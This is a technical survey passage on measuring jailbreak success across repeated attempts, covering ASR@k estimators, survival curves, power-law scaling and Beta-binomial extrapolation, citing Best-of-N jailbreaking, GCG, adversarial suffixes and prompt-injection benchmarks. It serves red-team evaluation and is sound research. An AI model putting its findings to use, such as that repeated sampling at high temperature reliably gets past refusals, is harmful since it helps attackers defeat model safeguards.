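The obvious way to measure ASR@k is to make $k$ attempts at each goal and count the goals reached. This is unbiased but noisy, since each goal contributes a single yes or no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, faced the same problem when they measured how often a model writes at least one correct program in $k$ tries. Their solution was to generate more samples than $k$ and use all of them. If a goal gets $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that goal is

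$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator counts the ways to pick $k$ failures, so the fraction is the share of sets of $k$ attempts that contain no success. If fewer than $k$ attempts failed, every set contains a success and the estimate is 1. The ASR@k for the whole test is the average of this estimate over all goals.

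The following table applies this to four goals with ten attempts each.

| Goal | Successes in 10 | ASR@1 | ASR@3 | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 3 | 30% | 70.8% | 91.7% |
| D | 6 | 60% | 96.7% | 100% |
| **Average** | | **25%** | **49.4%** | **60.4%** |

For goal B and $k=5$, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts out of ten. Half of them, 126, miss the one success, so the estimate is 50%.

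The estimator is unbiased because any set of $k$ independent attempts contains only failures with probability $(1-p)^k$. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the method as averaging over many overlapping sets, which reduces the noise without changing the expected value.

Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed rate $c/n$ into the formula for independent attempts gives an estimate that is too low on average, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. For goal B, this formula gives $1-0.9^5\approx41\%$ rather than 50%, and the average over the four goals falls from 60.4% to 55.8%, though one table can't show which figure is closer to the truth. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows, so with this formula a tester who makes more attempts per goal would report a higher ASR@k for the same attack.

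Pooling the goals first causes a different error. The average one-shot rate in the table is 25%, which would give a five-attempt rate of $1-0.75^5$, or 76%. This is far above 60.4% because extra attempts do little for goals that are already easy or practically impossible.

For large $n$ the binomial coefficients become too big for ordinary computer arithmetic, so it is better to compute the fraction as a product:

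$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right).$$

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) applies the same estimator to jailbreaks, using 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. It treats the fraction as the probability that $k$ attempts all fail.

The estimator can't give a result for $k$ larger than $n$. It also requires the tester to fix $n$ in advance and complete all $n$ attempts. Many attack programs stop at the first success to save money, which leaves $c=1$ for every goal they achieve and makes the formula invalid. The methods described below for analyzing the number of attempts until the first success suit those records better.

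### Comparing attacks with different numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. Generation Exploitation, a method by Huang and colleagues, keeps the request the same and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. GCG ran for 500 steps and then got a single response.

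The comparison therefore compared the best of 392 responses with a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have taken 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced along the way and counted a goal as reached if any of them worked.

They also reran the settings experiment with 49 responses per request at each setting. The one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 at almost all settings, while ASR@49 rose steeply with temperature. GCG's published ASR of 0.31 was the better single-response result if the two figures are comparable, but they come from separate experiments.

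A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but raised the success rate of others from almost zero to a small value. Suppose one request's success rate goes from 0% to 5% and another's from 50% to 45%. The average stays at 25%, but ASR@49 rises from 50% to 96%. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single try and 0.8 with a hundred.

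Repeating an unchanged request can therefore rival a jailbreak that gets many attempts. For each of their 160 requests, Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts but the unchanged request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat each unchanged request 50 times, at the very high temperature of 2.0, and reached an ASR of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6.

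The 0.83 is an imprecise measure of how unsafe the model was. The judge was not the one that Chu and colleagues had used, many of the requests were harmless to begin with, and 50 responses give a judge 50 chances to make a false positive. The first two problems also limit what can be concluded from the gap of 0.05. Still, a jailbreak that needs 50 attempts should have to outperform 50 attempts without it. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models may resist repeated attempts much better, but tests of any model need a matched baseline.

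Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna-7B, according to their rubric judge, rewriting succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 answers per goal, and DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one. When they allowed both attacks at most five answers per goal, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

Part of that fall may have occurred because rewriting explored fewer starting points. They had cut it from five restarts to one to reduce the number of answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of fewer starting points from that of fewer answers, and nobody repeated the full runs to see how much the results vary by chance. It does show that rewriting beat DeepInception under only one allocation of attempts.

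Their experiment with unchanged requests, described earlier, likewise showed that a single refusal from Llama 2 7B in a safety test was weak evidence that it would keep refusing. When the model answered each of the 50 requests once, the rubric judge found no successes, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success on half of them. The temperature was the default of 0.8, so an extreme setting doesn't explain the result.

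### When every attempt must succeed

The opposite rule counts a goal only if all $k$ attempts succeed. With independent attempts, the probability is $p^k$. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced this measure because a company needs an agent to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. Its unbiased estimator has the same form as the one for ASR@k:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

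For the four goals in the table above, the estimated probability that all three attempts succeed ($k=3$) is 0%, 0%, 0.8% and 16.7%, an average of 4.4%. The average probability of at least one success in three attempts is 49.4%.

Recent models show similar gaps on ordinary work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.60% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks all 20 times, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by tasks completed every time, so the ranking also depended on the measure.

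The right rule depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chat model needs only one useful answer, so ASR@k is the relevant number. The stricter rule fits an attacker who must avoid any failure, for instance because one failed email would alert the victim, or who wants to share a prompt and needs it to work for others.

A low score under the stricter rule, which requires every attempt to succeed, is no evidence that a model is safe. If ten independent attempts each have a 50% chance of success, all ten succeed only 0.1% of the time, but at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time. The developer needs the model to resist all $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the model resists them all with probability $(1-p)^k$, which is the all-attempts rule applied to the defence.

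Monteuuis and colleagues proposed the stricter rule for jailbreaks after finding that prompts with high published success rates often failed when retried. While searching for a jailbreak, they send each candidate prompt to the model $k$ times and keep it only if every response is harmful. They apply the same rule during evaluation, running the judge $k$ times and requiring a harmful verdict each time.

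As $k$ rose from 1 to 10, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. It didn't fall at all when the judge's temperature was set to zero. The decline therefore came from inconsistent verdicts by the judge, and doesn't measure how reliably the attacks worked on the models. A tester can remove that noise by making the judge deterministic, but this won't correct a biased judge.

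Repetition during the search is more informative about the attack. When the search required ten harmful results instead of one, the share of jailbreaks that later passed ten evaluations rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Some of these comparisons used only ten forbidden requests, so one request could change a result by ten percentage points.

### Attempts until the first success

Evaluators can also measure effort by recording the number of the attempt on which each goal first succeeded. Davidov and colleagues call this the time to unsafe sampling. If attempts are independent and have a fixed success probability $p$, this number follows a geometric distribution and averages $1/p$, or 100 attempts for $p=0.01$. Unlike $p$, it still has a clear meaning when the attacker learns from each refusal.

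If a tester runs out of budget before achieving a goal, the tester knows only that the first success would have taken more attempts than the budget allowed. Statisticians call such a record *censored*. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and the methods they developed, known as survival analysis, also work for attacks.

Suppose a tester has ten attack goals, makes up to 100 attempts at each, and moves on from a goal after reaching it. The tester reaches six goals, on attempts 1, 3, 8, 20, 45 and 45, and does not reach the other four within 100 attempts.

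| Attempt | Goals unreached before it | Goals reached on it | Share still unreached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 45 | 6 | 2 | 40% |
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 40% |

The last column is the *survival curve*. It starts at 100%, drops whenever the attacker achieves a goal and stays flat in between. The ASR at each budget is 100% minus the curve's value, so ASR@20 is 40% and ASR@100 is 60%. The median is the attempt at which the curve first drops to 50% or below, here attempt 45.

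The six successes alone have a mean of about 20 attempts and a median of 14. Both figures understate the effort because they leave out the four hardest goals. Leaving those out can also make the weaker of two attacks look better, because an attack that reaches only the easiest goals will have a low average.

This way of reporting has been common for image attacks. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks, then recomputes both with each failed attack counted as using the full budget of 10,000 queries. When fewer than half the attacks succeed, the recomputed median is 10,000, so the true median is unknown but at least that large. Lowd and Meek's median of 261,000 queries for spam filters also covers only successful runs, so it probably understates the effort.

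Counting each failure as the full budget of attempts gives a mean of 52.2 in the example. This is the average number of attempts made per goal before success or the end of the budget, and it equals the area under the survival curve. The average number needed to succeed could be far higher. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same quantity, the *restricted mean survival time*, for agents that could end an episode early or last the full 20 steps. Two restricted means are comparable only if the budgets match.

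To account for an attacker's total costs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* divides the cost of all runs, including failures, by the number of successes. The tester in the example made 522 attempts and succeeded six times, or 87 attempts per success. That is more than four times the average over the successes alone.

A full curve contains more information than any of these averages. *Square Attack* (2019) plots the success rate of several image attacks against the number of queries, both up to 200 and up to 10,000. SimBA, a rival attack, eventually levels off, while Square Attack and another rival keep improving. That difference matters to an attacker who can make many queries, but an average query count wouldn't show it.

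Sometimes goals have different budgets, for instance because a service outage interrupts part of the test. In the example, suppose the tester had to abandon two of the four unreached goals after attempt 30. Counting them as failures at 100 attempts would be wrong, because they never got that far. Dropping them would waste the 30 failures they did record. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* uses each goal for as long as it stayed in the test:

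$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $t_i$ is an attempt on which at least one goal succeeded, $d_i$ is the number of goals that succeeded on that attempt, and $n_i$ is the number of goals still in the test just before that attempt. *Too much information* (2022) uses the estimator for computer programs that were still running when the researchers had to stop them.

The share of goals not yet reached stays at 60% up to attempt 20. At attempt 45, only four goals are still in the test and two of them succeed, so the estimated share falls to $0.6\times(1-2/4)=30\%$. The estimated ASR@100 is therefore 70%. Counting the abandoned goals as failures would give 60%, and excluding them would give 75%.

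The estimate is reliable only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the attack was to succeeding, as is usually true of an outage. If a tester gives up on goals whose responses look hopeless, the goals left in the test are easier than the ones removed, and the curve overstates the attack's effectiveness. Davidov and colleagues therefore fix each prompt's budget before sampling begins. A tester can allot more samples to some prompts than to others, but the budget may not depend on the responses.

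## Estimating success at attempt budgets too large to run

The unbiased estimator for ASR@k requires at least $k$ attempts at every goal. With 159 goals and 1,000 attempts at each, testers must collect 159,000 responses and have the judge assess every one, and a determined attacker may make well over 1,000 attempts. To estimate ASR@k for a large budget, testers therefore make fewer attempts and extrapolate. Putting the average one-shot rate into the formula for independent attempts can give an estimate that is far too high, as the earlier example with four goals showed.

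### Unequal odds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results for several models on a prompt-injection benchmark with 28 scenarios. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario had those odds, the success rate within 15 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 37.6\%.$$

The measured rate was 20.0%.

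The most likely reason is that some scenarios are easy and others nearly impossible. Suppose half of them had a 6.2% chance of success per attempt and the other half had no chance. The one-shot rate would still be 3.1%, but the rate within 15 attempts would be 30.9%, because extra attempts would never succeed in the second half. If fewer scenarios accounted for the same average, the 15-attempt rate would be lower still. For any budget above one attempt, unequal chances give a lower success rate than equal chances with the same average.

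To extrapolate, a tester needs to know how the odds vary from goal to goal. If $p$ is the success probability of a single attempt at a randomly chosen goal, then

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right],$$

where the average runs over goals. At large $k$ the result depends almost entirely on the hardest goals. Whether a goal has odds of 25% or 75% makes no difference after 100 attempts, but odds of 0.1% and 0.001% lead to very different outcomes.

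### The power law and its explanation

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a paper that first appeared in 2024, tested the attack on models of that time with up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request. The attack reached 89% of goals on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are now old, but the shape of the curve has remained useful. Over several orders of magnitude, the success rate roughly followed a power law:

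$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}k)\approx a\,k^{-b}.$$

On log-log axes, the plot of $-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}k)$ against $k$ is a straight line with slope $-b$. Once attacks have succeeded on most goals, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}k)$ is nearly equal to the share of goals not yet reached. With $b=0.3$, ten times as many attempts would then cut that share by about half.

This was puzzling because the chance that all $k$ attempts at a single goal fail is $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and this shrinks exponentially with $k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data on 159 requests and confirmed that each request followed the exponential curve and only the average over all requests followed the power law.

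Schaeffer and colleagues explained the power law by the number of goals with a very low probability of success per attempt. After $k$ attempts, the goals not yet reached are mostly those with a probability below about $1/k$. If the share of goals with a probability below $x$ is proportional to $x^b$ for small $x$, the unreached share is therefore roughly proportional to $k^{-b}$. They proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears if and only if the density of goals with success probability $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero.

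Suppose that half of the goals have odds of 1 in 10 per attempt, a quarter 1 in 100, an eighth 1 in 1,000, and so on. On average, about 33% of the goals remain unreached after 100 attempts at each, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. The share halves with each tenfold increase in attempts because the increase is enough to reach nearly all the goals in one more group, and the harder groups that remain contain half as many goals.

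The explanation also accounts for the exception of Llama 3 8B, where the success rate of Best-of-N rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack could reach every goal on that model within the budget, so there were no nearly impossible goals to slow the rise.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why extending a straight line fitted to the first hundred attempts gives poor predictions for larger budgets. The points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve can also have a different slope from the later part. In the paper's tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

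### Fitting the odds with SABER

The alternative is to estimate how the odds of success vary between goals and calculate the curve from that. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called SABER. It first makes $n$ attempts at each of $K$ goals and counts the successes $s_i$ for each goal $i$.

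SABER represents the odds by a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its density is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1},$$

and its mean, which is also the one-shot ASR, is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density rises without limit towards zero odds. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more sharply the goals pile up there. Near zero this is the same shape that produces a power law, with $b=\alpha$.

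A simple way to find $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would be to compute each goal's observed rate $s_i/n$ and fit a Beta distribution to those rates. That treats a goal with no successes in ten attempts as if its odds were exactly zero, although odds of 5% would produce the same record 60% of the time. Feng and colleagues instead calculate how likely each count is, allowing for chance in the attempts as well as differences between goals. This gives the *Beta-binomial* distribution,

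$$P(s_i)=\binom{n}{s_i}\frac{B(s_i+\alpha,\;n-s_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. They multiply these probabilities over all goals and choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the product largest. Goals with no successes count as evidence of low odds, without forcing those odds to zero.

Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over the Beta distribution then gives the exact share of goals that survive $N$ attempts:

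$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large $N$ the second fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-C\,N^{-\alpha},\qquad C=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}.$$

The tester has also measured ASR@n directly, and can use it to remove $C$. Writing the formula once for $n$ and once for $N$, then dividing one by the other, gives what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

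$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

This method starts from the measured point and uses the fitted distribution only for the slope beyond it, so an error in $\beta$ affects the estimate less.

Kazdan and colleagues fit the same distribution but spread the attempts across goals differently. Their program always picks a goal with the fewest successes so far and, among those, one with the fewest attempts. They derived the least noisy allocation for a simpler estimator than their own. It gives more attempts to goals with a success rate near $1/(2k)$, where $k$ is the target number of attempts (1 in 2,000 for a target of 1,000), so attempts at easy goals are mostly wasted.

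This seems to conflict with Davidov and colleagues' rule that a goal's budget must not depend on its responses, but the analysis is different. A plain average of success rates can become biased if earlier results decide where the next attempt goes. The Beta-binomial fit avoids this bias because it uses every goal's full record of successes and attempts, and the rule for choosing the next goal cancels out of the calculation. A tester who chooses goals using anything outside that record, such as how close the model seemed to complying, loses this protection.

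### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 goals from the HarmBench benchmark. They made 10,000 attempts per goal for each of the 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They then predicted ASR@1000 from only 100 attempts per goal and compared the prediction with the rate from the full data.

SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that put each goal's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results table.

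The baseline did badly because it treats every goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, so it is easy to beat. Some of the 12 cases were also easy to predict. In one, the attack had already reached every goal, and both methods were exactly right. SABER did worst on random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini under a general-purpose judge, where it predicted a success rate of 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Its prediction was too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in two. Underestimating the rate is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

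Small budgets also gave useful results. The mean error was 2.15 points with 159 goals and 50 attempts each, and 2.27 points with 40 goals and 200 attempts each, so the way these roughly 8,000 attempts were split hardly mattered. With only about 800 attempts in total, 80 goals with ten attempts each gave the lowest mean error, 2.98 points. In a simulation with plenty of goals available, about ten attempts per goal gave the most precise estimate of $\alpha$, because covering more goals helped more than measuring each one closely.

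The anchored estimator's confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in $\alpha$. It treats the measured ASR@n as exact and the Beta distribution as correct. The fit was acceptable in nine of the 12 combinations, and Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits partly to clusters of goals with success probabilities near 0 or 1. A tester can check the model more directly by fitting it to the first 20 attempts, predicting the success rate at 100, and comparing the prediction with the measured rate before extrapolating further.

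### The GPT-5.6 Sol figures

A Beta distribution has two parameters, so the two figures for Sol are enough to determine one. The following calculation is only an illustration, because it uses these two averages, while SABER itself uses the success count of every goal.

The one-shot rate requires $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)=0.031$. Putting $N=15$ into the exact formula and setting the result to 20.0% gives $\alpha\approx0.146$ and $\beta\approx4.56$. Then $C\approx1.231$, and

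$$\mathrm{ASR@}1000\approx1-1.231\times1000^{-0.146}\approx55\%.$$

The anchored estimator gives about 57%, because its large-$N$ approximation is a little off when $n$ is only 15.

The same two measurements fit equally well with another assumption, that 22.4% of scenarios have odds of 13.8% and the rest are impossible. The table compares both assumptions with the equal-odds formula.

| Attempts | Equal odds | Beta distribution | Two groups |
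|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 95.7% | 37.5% | 22.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% | 22.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 68% | 22.4% |

The measurements rule out the first column of predictions but don't distinguish between the other two. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of success per attempt is below 1 in 1,000 in about 48% of scenarios and below 1 in a million in about 18%, but 15 attempts are too few to confirm this. Success counts for each scenario would help distinguish the Beta distribution from the two-group assumption, which predicts that most scenarios never yield a success and the rest yield successes at a similar rate.

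Even if the Beta distribution is right, its parameters are uncertain. With 28 scenarios, the standard error of a rate like 20.0% would be about six points. If the one-shot rate stayed at 3.1% but the true rate within 15 attempts were 15%, the prediction for 1,000 attempts would fall to about 37%. If the true rate within 15 attempts were 25%, the prediction would rise to about 74%.

The benchmark also has only 1,130 attacks, an average of about 40 per scenario, so an attacker who wanted to make 1,000 attempts at one scenario would soon have to write new attacks or repeat old ones. Anthropic selected attacks that transferred well between models, so new ones could easily succeed less often than those in the set.

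### Why attack rankings can cross

Two attacks with different values of $\alpha$ improve at different speeds. Feng and colleagues compared ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, with Best-of-N, which changes the text at random. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often with one attempt, but Best-of-N had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The table shows the success rates implied by the Beta distributions they fitted using the HarmBench judge.

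| Attempts | ADV-LLM ($\alpha=0.16$, $\beta=0.44$) | Random text changes ($\alpha=0.37$, $\beta=2.14$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

The measured rates at 1,000 attempts were 75% and 93%. ADV-LLM works well on some goals and almost never on others, so it succeeds on the easy goals early and then improves more slowly. Random changes are less effective on a typical easy goal, but there are fewer goals on which they almost never work.

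The share of unreached goals falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, so a small $\alpha$ means slow growth. One passage in the paper has this backwards, saying that a small $\alpha$ makes risk grow rapidly. The paper's own formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a target rate $\tau$ shows the correct relationship:

$$\hat N_\tau=n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is small, the exponent $1/\hat\alpha$ is large, and so is the required budget. Under the Beta distribution for Sol, the attacker would need about 475 attempts per scenario to reach half of the scenarios and about 29 million to reach 90%. Small errors in $\alpha$ also change these figures greatly. Feng and colleagues made much more accurate predictions when $\alpha$ was larger and the extrapolation was short. From 200 attempts per goal, they predicted that random changes would reach 95% of goals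 on Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts, and the true number was 484.

The ranking of two defences can change as the attempt budget grows. *Escaping Alignment* treats each goal as a barrier that the attacker must get over, and finds that if the average barrier height stays the same, more variation in height makes a model weaker at small budgets and stronger at large ones. A developer who compares two models by the attack success rate on a single attempt could therefore pick the one that is easier to break with many attempts.

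### Where extrapolation breaks down

#### Goals that are truly impossible

Under a Beta distribution no goal has odds of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% eventually. A real system may block some requests every time, for instance with a fixed filter. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share $\pi$ of unreachable goals:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx(1-\pi)\left(1-C\,N^{-\alpha}\right).$$

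The curve then levels off at $1-\pi$. Estimating $\pi$ is difficult because a goal that hasn't been achieved in 100 attempts may be impossible or may have odds of 1 in 10,000 per attempt. Both explanations fit the records, but they lead to different predictions at a million attempts. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another curve that levels off, a saturating exponential in the attacker's compute, for four types of attack.

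#### A different shape near zero

The Beta distribution is convenient, but real odds may not follow it down to one in a million. *Escaping Alignment* reports that the exponent of the power law keeps changing as the number of attempts grows. On one small Qwen model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. The paper instead uses a nearly log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the odds roughly follow a bell curve. Very low odds are rarer under this distribution, and the success rate eventually rises faster than under a Beta distribution.

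The paper used data from the first 100 altered versions of each request to predict the share of goals that would survive 10,000. On two Qwen models, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate until fewer than one goal in 1,000 survived, so the choice would rarely matter in practice. On the larger model, their accuracy differed within a few hundred versions. Both models are small, and the main experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the input, which an outside attacker can't do.

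#### From polynomial to exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a more abrupt change. They found that an attack can move a model from slow power-law growth to much faster exponential growth. Their formula for the share of goals that survive $k$ attempts is

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}k\approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}.$$

If some goals are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest goal has some minimum chance of attack success, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. Adding an adversarial suffix to every request can make $\mu$ positive by raising the chance of success on the safest goals. Halder and colleagues saw the curve bend away from a power law for Llama 3.2 3B under this attack, while a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one.

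A tester could easily miss the change. Suppose an attack on the safest goal has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, so that $\mu\approx0.001$. At 100 attempts, the exponential factor lowers the surviving share by only about 10%, which is hard to see in noisy data, but at 10,000 attempts it divides that share by about 22,000. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts would therefore greatly understate the risk at 10,000.

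*Escaping Alignment* attributes the bend instead to testing a limited number of goals. Any finite list has a hardest goal, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve follows that goal's exponential. In a repeat of the analysis on random subsets of the paper's goals, the bend came later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

The evidence from Halder and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because an attack that raises the odds of the hardest goal would also make a finite list run out sooner. Testing the same attack on a much longer list would help distinguish the two explanations. If the bend moves to larger budgets as goals are added, the list is at least partly causing it. The fast growth is real in either case for a developer who cares only about the goals on the list, but it may mislead one who wants to know about requests of that kind in general.

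An unreliable judge can produce the same bend. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of failed attempts at every goal, every goal appears to succeed at least 0.5% of the time, and the measured curve turns exponential even if some goals are impossible. In *Escaping Alignment*, the main judge, Granite, flagged 4.4% of responses on one Qwen model as harmful, but people who checked a sample agreed with only 14% of its flags. According to Granite, the hardest goal took about 100 attempts on average. With the stricter HarmBench judge, whose flags people agreed with 79% of the time, it would take more than 10,000. The budget at which growth turned exponential therefore depended heavily on the judge.

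#### Attempts that share their luck

These formulas assume independent attempts, but attempts that repeat one input are not independent. Suppose that one in ten altered versions of a request succeeds half of the time and the others never do, so the one-shot success rate is 5%. At least one of twenty attempts succeeds about 64% of the time if each uses a different version, but only about 10% of the time if they all use the same one, because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked a version that never works. A model fitted to one kind of attempt therefore can't be used to predict the other.

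Correlation also makes the results look more certain than they are. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, notes that correlated attempts and unequal cases make the usual confidence interval for a success rate less reliable. For example, a thousand responses spread across ten versions give less information about new versions than one response to each of a thousand versions.

#### Changes to the system or the attacker

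The fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe a particular combination of attack, model, set of goals and judge, not the model alone. For random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, switching the judge lowered the fitted $\alpha$ from 0.81 to 0.54 and the measured ASR@1000 from 97.6% to 88.0%.

The provider of a deployed service may respond during an attack, for example by suspending an account after a few hundred suspicious requests or updating a filter overnight. If it suspends every account after 200 attempts and the attacker can't open another, the relevant figure is ASR@200, whatever the curve predicts for 1,000. If the attacker can open new accounts freely, the limit adds work or expense but may not change the chance of success. An extrapolation from attempts on an unprotected model doesn't reflect either case.

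An attacker can also use earlier results to improve later attempts. Kazdan and colleagues state that their method excludes such attacks. *Cortex* counts the whole multi-step search in such an attack as one trial with its own budget.

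## Measuring effort when attackers learn as they go

The formulas for large attempt budgets assume that an attacker knows no more on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Real attackers read refusals, drop approaches that fail and build on those that nearly work, so the chance of success on each attempt depends on earlier attempts.

Take the goals that an attacker has not reached before attempt $t$, and let $h_t$ be the share of them that the attacker reaches on that attempt. Whether or not the attacker learns,

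$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=1-\prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-h_t).$$

With repeated independent draws, $h_t$ stays level or falls, because attackers tend to achieve the easier goals first. If the attacker learns between attempts, $h_t$ can rise. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 1% of the remaining goals in each of the first ten attempts, then finds a better approach and succeeds on 20% in each of the next ten. The success rate within 20 attempts is about 90%. A tester who stopped after ten attempts and extrapolated at 1% per attempt would have predicted 18%.

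*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker model that improved suddenly while being trained against a defence called Data Sentinel. At first the attacker sent simple prompts, which all failed. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, refined them quickly and settled on one that exploited details of the defence. A test that ended during the early failures would have made the defence look strong. Against other defences the attacker improved more gradually.

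Attackers reuse what they learn from one goal on the next. A technique that took days to develop on one forbidden request may work on fifty others within minutes, so the number of attempts per goal may be a poor measure of total effort.

### Units of effort

If developing a technique costs $F$ and using it on one goal costs $c$, then reaching $m$ goals costs

$$F+mc.$$

If a technique takes seven hours to develop and two minutes to use, the first goal takes just over seven hours, but a hundred goals take an average of about six minutes each. Someone who copies the finished technique needs only the two minutes. A report that gives only the development time therefore covers the first attacker but not the copier, and the reverse is true if it gives only the time per use.

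Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity separates the effort of finding a technique from the effort of using it. "Discoverability" describes how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It gets the top score if the technique is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work. "Ease of weaponization" describes how little work remains once the attacker has it. The scale adds these scores to two others, for how much the attacker gains and on how many tasks, so the total alone doesn't show how much effort either step takes.

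The right unit depends on whose effort the tester wants to describe.

- *Queries* matter most to the operator of a deployed model, who can see them and may react. They say little about the attacker's expense when most of the work happens on a private copy of a model, as it can with GCG.
- *Compute* covers that private work, including any helper models that write or score prompts.
- *Expert hours* cover the human skill that neither of the other two captures.
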